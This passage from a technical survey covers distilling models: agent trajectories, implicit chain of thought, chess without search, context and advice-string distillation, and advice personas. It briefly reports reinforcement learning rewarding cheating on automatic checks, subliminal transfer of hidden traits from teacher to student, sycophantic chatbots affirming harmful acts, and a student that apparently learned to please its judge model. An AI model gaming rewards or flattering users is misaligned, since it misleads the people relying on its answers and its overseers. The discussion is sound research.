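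The CoT-proxy student never wrote a summary at test time. Kopiczko and colleagues suggest this is because summaries always followed an empty block in training, and at test time the block is full. Chen, Belkhale and colleagues (2025) found something similar with robots. In *Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning*, they trained a model to write its reasoning before moving a simulated robot arm, but left the reasoning out of some training examples. The model succeeded on about 90% of a standard set of tasks whether or not it wrote its reasoning during the test. *Revisiting Embodied Chain-of-Thought for Generalizable Robot Manipulation* (2026) reports that descriptions of movements helped a robot choose its actions more than high-level descriptions of the task did.

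The language agents still needed to reason, however. Switching off Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode lowered the CoT-proxy student's SWE-bench score from 21.7% to 5.1%, while the original model lost less than two points. So what the student learned depended on its own reasoning, and it hadn't simply memorized which action goes with which situation.

### Judgment at decision points

Most actions in a long task are routine, and a few decide how it ends. In *The Tasteful Agent*, Pan, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a student on those few. They looked for decision forks, points where an agent could go in two plausible directions and later events showed which was better. Some forks came from pairs of attempts at the same task, one successful and one failed. Others came from single runs in which an agent gave up on one approach and succeeded with another.

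In one software task, for example, agents had to make a set of tests work with several kinds of key storage. One agent kept a check that expected the name of one kind, and it failed. Another rewrote the check to accept any kind, and it succeeded.

Pan and colleagues made 502 questions from such forks, each showing the task, the work so far and the two directions. Models often pick whichever option comes first, so each question appears twice, with the options swapped, and a model must be right both times to get credit. Random guessing scores 25%. The best of the 14 models they tested, GPT-5.6 Sol, averaged 59.7%. Across all 14 models, accuracy averaged 62.3% when a decisive fact was already visible, but 21.0% when only further work would show which direction was better. Letting two of the models reason for longer made no clear difference.

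The teacher and student were both Qwen3.6-27B, but only the teacher's prompt contained the right choice. The teacher wrote out its reasoning, and the student learned to match the teacher's next-token probabilities at each token of that text. The student then wrote its own reasoning for the training questions, and further training raised the probability of the right choice after that reasoning. Each student was trained on half of the 390 software questions and tested on the other half, which came from different tasks.

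| Questions | Scoring rule | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training questions | Right in a single order | 48.6% | 92.9% |
| Unseen tasks | Right in both orders | 30.0% | 47.9% |
| Unseen tasks | Average of the two orders | 42.7% | 62.4% |

The top two rows use different rules, so the difference between them exaggerates how much the student memorized. The bottom row is the fairer comparison with the training questions. Using that row, the student gained 44 points on questions it had trained on and 20 on unseen tasks, so a little under half of the improvement carried over.

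The original model scored below 50% on a choice between two options partly because unreadable answers counted as wrong, so training could have raised the score just by making answers readable. Pan and colleagues also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two options, summed over both orders of the options, which doesn't require a readable answer. Measured this way, accuracy on unseen tasks rose from 53% to 74%, so the student's judgment did improve.

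The teacher in this experiment wrote reasoning to support an answer it already had, which Lee and colleagues found harmful in math. This may do less harm when the answer is one of two given options. Pan and colleagues expected a student trained only on the right choices to memorize them, but their main comparison is with the untrained model, so it doesn't show how much the reasoning added beyond the answers alone.

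They also tested whether better judgment improves an agent's work. Another copy of Qwen3.6-27B attempted 41 difficult software tasks that the student hadn't trained on. It succeeded on 14.6% without advice, 33.7% with notes giving the student's recommended direction at each fork, and 39.0% when all the recommendations were right. The forks came from earlier attempts at the same tasks, though, so the notes also showed where those attempts had gone wrong. They included an instruction to run tests before submitting, which could have helped by itself. A comparison with randomly chosen recommendations would separate these effects from the student's judgment.

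### Functions in place of outputs

A teacher can also write its policy down as a program. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Logic Distillation*, argue that a student trained on a teacher's outputs merely mimics them and can't cope with new situations. Their main test is a game in which a model moves three blue dots to surround an orange one. The method has four steps:

1. The teacher, GLM-4, divides the rules and strategy into functions, for instance one that lists the legal moves and one that picks the best of them.
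2. It writes a manual explaining what each function does and when to use it.
3. The student, a 9-billion-parameter version of GLM-4, trains on the manual.
4. During play, the student chooses a function at each stage, and a computer runs it.

For comparison, another student trained on about 103,000 of the teacher's moves. The researchers then changed the board by adding a forbidden area, which neither student had seen in training. They also tested the method on a simplified version of the card game 21.

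| Player | Pursuit game | With a forbidden area | Wins at 21 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teacher | 96% | 90% | 55.5% |
| Untrained student | 0% | 0% | 36.5% |
| Student trained on outputs | 88.5% | 52% | 48% |
| Student using functions | 100% | 100% | 59.5% |

The student trained on outputs lost much of its ability when the rules changed, and nearly all its failures came from illegal moves. The other student wrote a new function that removed the forbidden squares from the list of legal moves and kept winning every game.

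But the second student's performance also depends on the teacher's code, which it runs while it plays. The code calculates distances and checks legal moves without error. Luo and colleagues distinguish knowledge stored in a student's parameters from knowledge stored in reusable objects such as programs, and here much of the policy is in the program. An untrained student with the same functions might also have played well, but *Logic Distillation* doesn't test one. The method also needs a policy that someone can write as code, which is possible for a pursuit game but much harder for deciding how to repair unfamiliar software.

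### When outputs are enough

Students can learn more than how to mimic outputs, even in the pursuit game. The student trained on moves went from winning no games to winning 88.5% of them, and it couldn't have done that from new starting points by memorizing positions. Kopiczko and colleagues' students also solved new tasks after training on actions alone. On SWE-bench, none of the software projects in the test had appeared in training.

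An agent's actions reveal more of its policy than final answers do in math. *Learning Teacher Output Preferences from Final Responses for Reasoning Distillation* found that students trained only on Luna's final responses to math problems scored 8.9 points lower on GSM8K and 6.4 points lower on MATH-500 than students that also saw reconstructed reasoning. In AppWorld, Luna took about 17 turns per task and the student saw every action and its result, so each run was already a kind of worked solution, with less hidden reasoning behind each step. A run can also show how to recover from a mistake. Luo and colleagues give the example of a coding agent that makes too broad a change, sees a test fail and undoes the change. They warn that keeping only runs that succeed without mistakes would remove such episodes from the training data.

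However, the student must be able to supply the missing reasoning itself. Penaloza and colleagues also compared fine-tuning with and without the teacher's reasoning. For Qwen3 students with 4 and 8 billion parameters, neither method was consistently better. On simulated customer service, the 4B student scored 15.2% from actions alone and 12.4% with the reasoning, while the 8B student scored 12.8% from actions alone and 16.5% with the reasoning. But a Llama student that had been distilled from R1 and had failed every task before training reached 15.2% with the reasoning and 0.7% without it.

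Kopiczko and colleagues tested their students on new tasks, but with the same tools and general rules as in training. They did not test a change like the forbidden area, where the student trained on moves did worst.

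## Teaching a student to answer without writing its reasoning

Written reasoning is slow and uses a lot of compute because the model has to produce every token of it before the answer. Some developers therefore use reasoning in training and then remove it so that the student goes straight from question to answer. Researchers call this implicit chain of thought when the student still does something like the original reasoning inside the network.

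### Removing the reasoning in stages

Deng, Choi and Shieber (2024), in *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT*, removed the reasoning a few tokens at a time. To multiply 12 by 34, their student first learned to write 48 + 360 and then 408. Training went as follows:

1. The student trains on the question, the full working and the answer.
2. The researchers delete the first few tokens of the working from every example, and the student trains to write the rest of the working and the answer.
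3. They repeat step 2 until no working is left.

If the working is *z*₁ to *z*ₘ and the researchers have deleted the first *s* tokens, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\log p_\theta(y,\, z_{s+1}, \ldots, z_m \mid x)$$

Once 48 has gone, the student has to write 360 and 408 without it, so it needs some internal substitute for the missing step.

Training is fragile. Each deletion changes the task abruptly, so Deng and colleagues reset the optimizer's running statistics every time. In about 2% of cases, they also deleted extra tokens to give the student early practice at the next stage. Training failed when they deleted 16 tokens per pass through the data instead of 8. It also failed when they deleted the reasoning from the end first, perhaps because the last steps depend on all the others. Two runs were identical except for their random seed, but only one student learned 9-digit multiplication.

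The table compares this method with three others. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) introduced the earliest version of implicit chain of thought, in which a second network learns to predict the internal states of a teacher that writes out its reasoning.

| Task and student | Answers only | Predicted internal states | Working removed in stages | Written working |
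|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 × 4 digits, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| 5 × 5 digits, GPT-2 Small | 1% | 10% | 95% | 100% |
| 9 × 9 digits, GPT-2 Small | 0% | not tested | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 20% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | not tested | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | not tested | 51% | 68% |

On 9-digit multiplication, the student answered 11 times faster than one that wrote out its reasoning, and was almost as accurate. The method worked less well on the word problems in GSM8K, where Phi-3 scored only three points higher than it did when trained on answers alone.

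The multiplication result resembles the one for parity. GPT-2 Small could multiply without writing out its reasoning, but training on 808,000 bare answers didn't teach it to. *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* (2025) examined the internals of a student trained in stages and found that it had learned to combine digits far apart in the input, which ordinary training doesn't encourage. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) instead attributes the difficulty to writing numbers as a single line of digits. When the products of digits are laid out on a grid, each step involves only neighboring cells, and a model with 321 parameters is enough.

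### Fine-tuning on the answers of a slow process

A simpler method, called System 2 distillation, trains the student only on final answers. Psychologists sometimes call fast, automatic thinking System 1 and slow, deliberate thinking System 2. A model first answers a set of questions by a slow procedure, such as rewriting each question before answering it. The developer then discards the intermediate text and fine-tunes the same model to give the final answers directly. The developer doesn't need to know the right answers, and instead keeps an answer only if it wins a majority vote over several attempts or stays the same when the options are reordered.

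Researchers tried this with Llama-2-70B-chat. On one task, joining the last letters of several words, the model scored 30.0% answering directly and 44.5% when it rewrote the question first. After distillation, it scored 98.0% answering directly. The filter explains only part of this gain, since a student trained without it still scored 87.5%, about twice its teacher's score. The slow procedure also mattered, because fine-tuning on a majority vote of the model's direct answers gave only 69.5%.

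Distillation also worked for judging which of two replies is better. The slow procedure listed criteria, scored both replies on each, and combined the scores. The distilled model wrote four tokens. On a separate benchmark, it agreed with human experts more often than the slow procedure did in all eight question categories.

Training on answers alone failed on GSM8K. Only 57% of the majority answers in that training set were correct, which probably hurt, but Griot and colleagues also got poor math results from answer-only training when every answer was correct. Rewriting a question or listing criteria mainly directs the model to what matters, after which it may need only a step or two. But solving a math problem requires intermediate results that the final answers don't contain.

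### A reasoning output used only in training

In *Dual-Head Reasoning Distillation* (2025), Xu, Zhou and colleagues attached two outputs, or heads, to one network. The classification head uses the network's internal state at the end of the question to pick a label. The reasoning head predicts the text of the question, a teacher's rationale and the label, token by token. The researchers trained the network to minimize a weighted sum of the two heads' losses, then switched the reasoning head off. Hsieh and colleagues' student models also stopped writing reasons at test time, but used the same output for labels and reasons.

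The classification head takes its input from a point before the rationale, so rationales can help only through the shared parameters, as in Hsieh and colleagues' method. On seven language-understanding tasks, training on rationales raised the average score of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model from 86.3 to 87.5 and of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model from 77.3 to 81.6. Both models ran about a hundred times faster than the same models writing out their reasoning.

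The controls somewhat weaken the case for the rationales. More than half of the smaller model's gain came from COPA, a test of cause and effect, where its score rose from 72.2 to 89.2. But it scored 91.4 on COPA when the reasoning head trained on only the question and label. Averaged over all seven tasks, removing the rationales lowered the smaller model's score by 3.1 points and the larger model's by 1.5. Attaching rationales from the wrong questions lowered the scores by 16.5 and 5.0 points. Each result comes from a single run.

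### Chess without search

A chess engine chooses a move by searching, which means playing out many possible continuations. Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, tested how much of this search a neural network can replace. They had the engine Stockfish 16 spend 50 milliseconds on every legal move in every position from 10 million games on the website Lichess. This took the equivalent of 24 years of continuous running and produced 15.3 billion estimates of the chance of winning after a given move.

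The researchers divided the scale from 0% to 100% into 128 bins and trained a transformer to predict each move's bin. During a game, the network rates every legal move without playing out the opponent's reply, and a program plays the move with the highest expected value.

The largest version, with 270 million parameters, reached a rating of 2895 in fast games against people on Lichess, which is grandmaster level. It can't have done this by memorizing positions, because almost every game soon reaches a position that no earlier game contained. It also solved 95.4% of 10,000 chess puzzles, and only 1.3% of their starting positions were in its training data.

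Against other programs, the network was rated 2299, while the Stockfish setting used to train it was rated 2713. Chess masters who reviewed the games found that most losses to programs came from a single tactical mistake, which a short search would usually catch. The network was also bad at finishing games it had nearly won, because it scored many winning moves equally and kept switching plans. When its top five moves all had a predicted winning chance above 99%, Stockfish chose among them, so the rated games included some search.

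#### Move values and copied moves

Ruoss and colleagues also compared three training targets, using a smaller network with 9 million parameters. The table shows how much higher each student was rated than the one that copied Stockfish's best move.

| Training target | Same games | Same number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| Value of every legal move | +492 | +252 |
| Value of each position | +257 | +264 |
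| Best move only | 0 | 0 |

Rating every legal move produces about 30 times as many examples from the same games, which accounts for much of the gap in the first column. But with 40 million examples each, both students that learned values were still about 250 points ahead of the copying student, enough to score roughly 80% in a match against it. The best move alone doesn't show whether the second-best was nearly as good or would have lost the game. Ruoss and colleagues suspect that training on probabilities for all the moves would close most of the gap, as soft labels do for classifiers, but they didn't test this.

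Rusu and colleagues found the reverse in Atari games and attributed this to the squared-error loss. In chess, a student trained with a squared-error loss solved 80.8% of puzzles, only slightly fewer than the 82.0% solved with a loss that gives partial credit to neighboring bins. *Stop Regressing* (2024) reports that the partial-credit loss let a large network match AlphaZero on puzzles when AlphaZero searched with 400 simulations.

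Other networks have reached a higher level of play without search. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) studies BT4, a Leela Chess Zero network that plays at grandmaster level, choosing each move in a single pass. Search still helps, though. In Ruoss and colleagues' tournament, an earlier Leela network scored 2418 without search and 2858 with it.

### Fixed computation per token

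A transformer does a fixed amount of work for each token, which limits what a student can learn to do without writing its reasoning. GPT-2 Small has 12 layers, and each layer can use only the results of the layers before it. A student that answers directly can therefore do at most 12 layers of work in sequence before it writes the first digit. If the student writes its reasoning, each token goes back in at the first layer, and the next pass can build on it. The written reasoning for a 9-digit multiplication is 246 tokens long, which allows up to about 3,000 layers of work in sequence.

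Twelve layers can still replace 246 tokens if many of the steps don't depend on each other. Adding up 64 numbers one at a time takes 63 steps, but repeatedly adding them in pairs takes only six rounds. In long multiplication, the network can work out several partial products at once. The student also gets another pass through its layers for each digit of the answer, which has up to 18 digits. A GSM8K answer is usually two tokens long, which may be one reason the method helped less there.

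If each step of a procedure depends on the one before, and there are more steps than the student has layers, the student can't carry it out without writing some steps down, however good the training data are. GPT-2 Small never learned to do 11-digit multiplication without writing any working. But when only part of the working was removed, its accuracy stayed above 70% and it ran four times as fast as when it wrote all of it. Chess also seems to require a minimum number of layers. Among networks with the same number of parameters, those with 8 to 32 layers solved about 80% of the puzzles, while those with 2 or 4 layers solved at most 55%.

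The student can get around the limit by taking several internal steps without writing them out. In Coconut, CODI and similar methods, the network feeds its internal state back in as the next input, so the computation passes through more layers in sequence. According to *SIM-CoT* (2025), Coconut supervises only the answer, and training is more stable when each internal step has its own target.

### Competition math and unfamiliar problems

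Multiplication always follows the same steps, but a reasoning model's traces for hard math problems are long and differ from one another. In *When Internalization Fails*, Heddaya, Roberts and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 student on traces from R1 and QwQ-32B for competition problems. Shortening the traces in stages, much as Deng and colleagues did, brought little benefit. Cutting off the student's reasoning after a fixed number of tokens saved few tokens overall, because the student wrote more text afterwards.

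The best short target was the text the teacher writes after it finishes reasoning, which usually presents the solution. It worked better than a generic summary of the trace of the same length. A student trained on this text still writes out a solution, so it has learned to write less rather than to do the work inside the network. Jiang, Lu and colleagues observe a related asymmetry between models in *Teach Small Models to Reason by Curriculum Distillation*. A strong reasoning model can solve hard problems with very little written reasoning, but an ordinary model collapses when it has to rely on its own reasoning.

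A procedure the student has absorbed might also be narrower than one it writes out. Kalwar, Palod and Kambhampati test this in *Masked Distillation*, using grade-school math and Countdown, a number puzzle that requires search. A student with half a billion parameters either learns to predict the solution given 0, 100 or 1,000 tokens of the teacher's trace, or trains on the full trace. The researchers compare SFT with on-policy distillation in each case, which helps separate the effect of hiding the reasoning from that of the training method. *Masked Self-Distillation* (2026) examines the same question in larger Qwen3 models.

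Chess gives some reason for concern, because the student learned something narrower than its teacher's procedure. Stockfish's search works from any starting position, but the 9-million-parameter network was much weaker at Fischer random chess, which has nearly the same rules but starts with the back-row pieces in a random order. Its rating was 2054 in ordinary chess and 1539 in this version. The size of the drop is approximate because Lichess rates the two games separately, and nobody tested the largest network on Fischer random chess. The distilled judge did well on questions from a new source, but it was making the same judgment as in training.

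### Context distillation

Developers can also remove an instruction after training. In context distillation, the teacher is a model with some extra text *c* in its prompt, and the student is a copy of the same model without it. The student learns to act as if the text were still there, for instance by minimizing

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,p_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot \mid c, x)\big)$$

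If *c* asks for answers that a child could follow, the trained student gives simple explanations without being asked. Deng and colleagues describe each stage of their method as context distillation in which the context is one token of reasoning. The student that learned a preference for owls from lists of numbers is an accidental example of context distillation, since its teacher had an instruction that the student never saw.

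A student model can usually absorb an instruction more easily than a calculation. An instruction describes how to work but contains no intermediate results, and the student can still write out its reasoning when a problem needs it.

### Advice strings

A 2026 proposal called advice string distillation would replace some reinforcement learning with context distillation. A developer first searches for text, called the advice string, that improves a model's performance on a task when included in the prompt. The developer then uses on-policy distillation to train the model to behave the same way without the text. This is repeated for many tasks, building up from simple skills to complex ones.

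The claimed benefit is safety. Reinforcement learning rewards whatever passes an automatic check, including cheating, and it changes millions of parameters in ways nobody can read. With advice strings, optimizing for a high score changes a text instead. Before training, people can read that text, edit it, or reject it if it tells the model to cheat.

The proposal's main example comes from a challenge set by the mathematician Terence Tao. A model has to decide whether one algebraic law implies another for every possible operation, and competitors supply a cheat sheet for its prompt. The leading sheet has 46 rules, which the model tries in order. One rule, used only if no earlier rule applies, is to answer "false" if every variable in the first law appears at least twice. This is sometimes wrong. For example, the rule gives "false" for whether *x*·*y* = *y*·*x* implies (*x*·*y*)·*z* = *z*·(*x*·*y*),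 but the implication holds because the second law is the first with *x*·*y* in place of *x* and *z* in place of *y*.

A reader can find this mistake before any training, which supports the proposal. But the sheet led the competition with the mistake in it, so searching for a high score can produce shortcuts in text too. Many of its other rules depend on how often each variable occurs and come with no explanation, so a person can read them without knowing why they work or when they will fail.

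The proposal includes no experiments. It is unclear whether a search over texts could match the gains from reinforcement learning, which can teach a model things that no short instruction would bring out. It is also unclear which training prompts to use and whether hundreds of updates could build on one another without damaging earlier ones.

The safety claim also assumes that the text describes everything the update changes. Subliminal learning is a reason to doubt this, since here too the teacher and student start from the same parameters. An advice string found by automatic search might also affect the model in ways its wording doesn't suggest. Comparing the model before and after distillation on requests unrelated to the advice could reveal such changes.

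## Giving advice: copying replies or learning which approach fits

A program can check the answer to a multiplication problem, but not a reply to someone who asks whether to leave a marriage. Several replies might help, and the one the person likes best may not be the one that helps most. A good adviser comforts some people and challenges others, so a student model has to learn how to choose an approach as well as how to write a reply.

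Developers have usually taken examples of advice from online forums, where people post their problems and others vote on the replies. In *TuringAdvice*, Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned an 11-billion-parameter T5 model on about 600,000 pieces of advice from Reddit. Human judges preferred the model's advice to the top-voted human reply only 14.5% of the time, compared with 41% for the second-highest-voted human reply.

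Five years later the result had reversed. In *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), experts compared top-voted Reddit advice with advice from language models and ranked the models' advice higher overall and on effectiveness and warmth. A current model may have little to learn from forum replies about how to write advice, but it could still learn from them when to comfort and when to challenge.

Users' ratings are a poor guide to good advice. Stanford University (2026) describes a study in *Science* in which chatbots often affirmed what users had done, even when it was harmful or illegal. The agreeable chatbots made users more convinced that they were right and less empathetic, but users still preferred them. Training a model on such preferences rewards it for agreeing.

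### Five advisory personas

Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, tested whether models vary their approach and whether a student can learn to. They call the approach of a single reply its advisory persona, and define it with two scales:

- **Hedonic impact (*H*)** is how the reply is likely to feel at the moment of reading. It runs from −1 (hard to hear) through 0 (neutral) to +1 (soothing).
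- **Agency and reality orientation (*E*)** runs from −2 to +2. A negative score means that the reply distorts the situation or bypasses the person's own judgment. Zero means purely practical help, and a positive score means that the reply helps the person see the situation clearly and make a choice.

The table shows the five personas, with invented replies to someone who wants to leave a job and open a bakery.

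| Persona | Typical scores | Invented reply |
|---|---|---|
| Healer | *H* = +1, *E* above 0 | "It makes sense that you want out. What savings would you need to feel ready?" |
| Stoic | *H* = −1, *E* above 0 | "Your plan has no money for rent, and you need to face that before you resign." |
| Technician | *H* = 0, *E* = 0 | "List six months of costs, then apply for a food license." |
| Enabler | *H* = +1, *E* below 0 | "Follow your heart and it will all work out." |
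| Doomer | *H* = −1, *E* below 0 | "Bakeries fail, and yours will too." |

Enabler and Doomer are the failed versions of Healer and Stoic. Making a model less agreeable lowers only *H*, which can turn an Enabler into a Doomer without making the advice more useful.

The labels are coarse. A blunt reply that contains only practical steps (*H* = −1, *E* = 0) counts as Doomer, even if it is neither cynical nor wrong.

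### Persona collapse

Kumar and colleagues took 1,280 posts from 13 Reddit forums on subjects such as marriage, debt, depression and domestic violence. They compared the top-voted human replies with replies from three leading models of late 2025. The table shows how often each source took the Healer approach, according to three judge models.

| Source of replies | GPT-5.4-nano as judge | Gemma as judge | Qwen as judge |
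|---|---|---|---|
| People | 46.2% | 13.8% | 14.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 99.8% | 78.8% | 92.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 95.5% | 63.4% | 75.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 91.3% | 55.4% | 65.4% |

The researchers also calculated an effective number of personas,

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \exp\Big(-\sum_c p_c \log p_c\Big)$$

where *p*<sub>c</sub> is the share of replies with persona *c*. It is 1 if every reply has the same persona and 5 if all five are equally common. With GPT-5.4-nano as judge, people scored 3.87 and the models between 1.01 and 1.45. Kumar and colleagues call this narrowing persona collapse. All three judges found it, though only GPT-5.4-nano found it to be nearly total.

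People varied their approach with the subject. On the domestic violence forum, 26% of their replies were something other than Healer. On a forum that judges personal disputes, the figure was 93% for posts where the forum had decided the poster was in the wrong. No model went above 26% on any subject. The human replies were not necessarily better, though, as GPT-5.4-nano classed 41% of them as Enabler or Doomer.

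The reassuring approach seems to come largely from the training that turns a base model into an assistant. Kumar and colleagues tested four released versions of Olmo-3-7B, an open model, on 1,652 situations. The Healer share was 26.9% for the base model, 70.2% after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 74.0% for the finished Instruct model. The base model needed a different prompt format, which may account for some of the difference.

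### Three ways to imitate a human reply

The obvious remedy is to train on human advice. Kumar and colleagues trained three student models from Instruct, using 6,610 situations from Reddit, Stack Exchange, a counseling site and a career-advice site. The first learned to write only the human reply. The second learned to write a short plan based on the reply's two scores, and then the reply.

The third learned to write a rationale before the reply, which Kumar and colleagues call inverse-process distillation. Human advisers rarely record their reasoning, so GPT-5.4 reconstructed it from the post, the human reply and the reply's scores. It inferred what the adviser might have noticed, then described the important details, what the person needed and how to respond, as if reading the post for the first time. These rationales are post-hoc, much like those in *STaR*, and nobody knows whether they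 match what the advisers were thinking.

All three students regained the variety of human advice. The table also shows how 178 people rated their replies.

| Measure | Instruct | Reply alone | Plan, then reply | Rationale, then reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effective number of personas | 2.33 | 4.22 | 4.08 | 4.40 |
| Wins against the other replies, immediate preference | 65.4% | 36.5% | 31.6% | 36.8% |
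| Wins against the other replies, longer-term help | 66.7% | 38.3% | 33.7% | 38.2% |
| Honesty about risks and responsibility, change on a 7-point scale | – | −1.47 | −1.60 | −1.49 |
| Potential harm, change on a 7-point scale | – | +1.20 | +1.19 | +1.06 |

The students had learned to challenge people, but often not constructively. In 199 situations where the human reply was Stoic, between 57% and 68% of the students' replies were Doomer. Where the human reply was Healer, 27% to 31% of the students' replies were Enabler, compared with 12.5% of Instruct's.

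In one post, a man says he takes fatty food away from his wife because it makes her ill, and asks whether he is in the wrong. Instruct called his concern commendable. The student trained on replies alone wrote "YTA. You need to work on your attitude," using the forum's abbreviation for a judgment against the poster. The student trained on rationales wrote that he didn't know his wife's medical history, even though he had described it in the post.

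The 178 raters were Americans who said they had experience giving advice. Each rater read four situations with six unlabeled replies to each, two of which came from Instruct with special prompts. They ranked the replies twice, once by what the person would most want to receive now and once by what would help in the longer term. In both rankings, they placed each imitation student above Instruct only about a quarter of the time. Kumar and colleagues had predicted that imitation would improve the ratings when they registered the study. The study fell short of its planned 300 participants, but the differences are large.

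The rationale helped little. The student that learned it gave slightly more varied replies and had slightly lower harm ratings than the one trained on replies alone, but it won no more often. It still had to reproduce the human reply word for word, faults included.

*HumanLM* (Wu, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in models trained to predict how particular people would reply to news, posts and emails. A judge scored how well each prediction captured the points of the real reply. An untrained Qwen3-8B averaged 9.5, a student that imitated replies 6.5, and a student that also imitated reconstructed thoughts 8.6. The students that imitated copied people's tone but often took the opposite position. Reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for both the reply and a correct description of the person's stance, emotions and goals averaged 13.2. All of these scores are low,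 and predicting someone's reply is a different task from advising them well.

### Why imitation failed

Poor human replies only partly explain the drop in honesty. Kumar and colleagues trained another student on the human replies that a judge had rated best. It still lost 0.7 to 1.2 points for honesty, depending on the judge, while a student trained on randomly chosen human replies lost 1.0 to 1.5.

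Training on human text also made the model worse at other tasks. The student trained on human replies alone lost 23 points on a test of following instructions and 18 on grade-school math, while students trained on model-written replies lost at most 3 points on either. In a sample of 256 posts, the imitation students seriously misread between 31% and 42%, while Instruct seriously misread less than 5%. A forum reply is often a one-line verdict, and a student that copies it doesn't learn the careful reading that may have come before it.

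Forum votes are also an unreliable measure of good advice. In *AdvisorQA*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) trained Llama and Mistral models on replies from a Reddit forum for practical tips, then trained them further using the votes. Imitating the replies made the models' advice more helpful but more harmful. PPO, a reinforcement learning method, increased both effects. Direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to prefer the better of two given replies, recovered most of the lost safety.

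The main helpfulness score came from a model trained to predict the same forum's votes, so it partly measured how well the students had learned which replies the forum's users upvote. The researchers also deliberately included threads from a sister forum for unethical tips, which contributed to the harm. The votes were noisy, partly because early replies have an advantage. When people compared the top two replies to a question, they agreed with the forum's ranking 67% of the time.

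### Using the human reply as a guide

Kumar and colleagues therefore tried taking only the approach from the human reply and letting the model choose the words. They first checked whether Instruct could do this without training. In 7.9% of the situations that called for a challenge, it wrote a constructive one in at least one of six attempts. This rose to 23.1% when its prompt included the reconstructed rationale. So the model could sometimes challenge people well, but it rarely did so without the rationale.

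The recipe that worked best has four steps:

1. Instruct writes six replies to each situation, three as usual and three with the reconstructed rationale in its prompt.
2. A judge compares each reply with the human one on both scales and picks the closest.
3. The student trains by SFT to write that reply when given only the situation.
4. The student then trains by reinforcement learning. It writes eight replies to each situation, and a judge that can't see the human reply scores their quality.

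If *h* and *e* are a reply's differences from the human reply on the two scales, step 2 picks the reply with the smallest |*h*| + |*e*|. The reward in step 4 is the average of five ratings from 1 to 7, with harm and unnecessary length reversed:

$$R_Q = \tfrac{1}{5}\big[q_{\text{tone}} + q_{\text{understanding}} + q_{\text{honesty}} + (8 - q_{\text{harm}}) + (8 - q_{\text{length}})\big]$$

The first three steps resemble context distillation, since Instruct uses the rationale to write text that the student learns to produce without it. The student never has to write the rationale itself.

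The researchers compared this recipe with twelve others, including the three kinds of imitation. Persona fit is the share of replies that match the constructive version of the person's approach. If the person replied as a Doomer, the target is Stoic, and if they replied as an Enabler, the target is Healer. The next two columns show how often the model made a central challenge without contempt, first in situations where a judge thought one was needed, then in situations where a judge thought it wasn't. All figures are averages over two judge models.

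| Training | Persona fit | Challenge when needed | Challenge when not needed | Honesty rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Instruct) | 23.6% | 13.5% | 2.0% | – |
| SFT: human reply | 12.5% | 52.6% | 11.7% | −1.10 |
| SFT: plan, human reply | 11.1% | 53.7% | 14.5% | −1.05 |
| SFT: rationale, human reply | 16.0% | 55.5% | 11.5% | −0.80 |
| SFT: random guided reply | 30.2% | 34.9% | 3.6% | +0.23 |
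| SFT: best-quality reply | 30.6% | 34.5% | 3.0% | +0.35 |
| SFT: closest approach | 32.6% | 39.5% | 4.5% | +0.40 |
| DPO: best against worst quality | 28.7% | 20.8% | 1.9% | +0.29 |
| DPO: closer against farther approach | 29.8% | 21.4% | 2.7% | +0.26 |
| RL: approach, scored separately | 30.1% | 30.3% | 2.5% | +0.31 |
| RL: approach, compared directly | 32.2% | 31.0% | 2.8% | +0.50 |
| RL: quality | 31.4% | 28.6% | 2.8% | +0.64 |
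| SFT on closest approach, then RL on quality | 40.7% | 51.0% | 6.4% | +0.98 |
| DPO on approach, then RL on quality | 34.8% | 33.0% | 3.5% | +0.73 |

The best student challenged people nearly as often as the imitators when a challenge was needed, and about half as often when it wasn't. Much of the early improvement came from the guided replies themselves, since training on a randomly chosen one raised persona fit to 30.2%. The recipes used different amounts of data and computation, so we can't use the table to rank SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in general.

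Persona fit can be misleading on its own. Prompting Instruct to consider what the person needed before replying raised its fit to 35.3%, more than any single stage of training did. But Instruct still challenged people no more often than before, so the improvement came from the other situations. The best student matched the human approach in only 26% of the cases that called for a challenge, up from 3% for Instruct.

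Reinforcement learning on quality raised the SFT student's persona fit by eight points, even though the reward never used the human reply. This is probably because, after SFT, more of the student's eight attempts contained a constructive challenge that the judge could reward.

In one post, a driver who had deliberately pulled out in front of a speeding car asked whether that was wrong. With quality training alone, the model first became more approving, then settled on mild criticism. The student that had learned the approach before quality training ended up calling the move reckless and pointing out the danger to both drivers.

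### The second human study

Another 159 people compared Instruct with three of the trained students. They ranked the best student above Instruct for expected longer-term help 56.3% of the time (95% interval 52.4% to 60.1%). For immediate preference, they ranked it above Instruct 49.5% of the time, which is about even.

The student improved much less according to people than according to the judge models. Its honesty rating rose by 0.98 points with the judges but by 0.15 with people. Its harm rating fell by 0.36 points with the judges but rose by 0.21 with people. One judge supplied the training reward, so the student may have learned to score well with that judge. But the other judge, which didn't supply the reward, made the same mistake about harm, so agreement between two models isn't strong evidence that advice is safe.

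The extra harm may come from challenging people who didn't need it, or from confident claims about things the post didn't mention. After SFT on guided replies, the student sometimes invented details, such as a "recent loss" in reply to a parent whose son had survived an overdose. Kumar and colleagues suggest that the reconstructed rationales went beyond what the posts supported and that the student learned to do the same, but they didn't test this.

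The second study didn't include the imitation students, and its raters and choices differed from those in the first, so it can't show directly how much better the best student is than an imitator.

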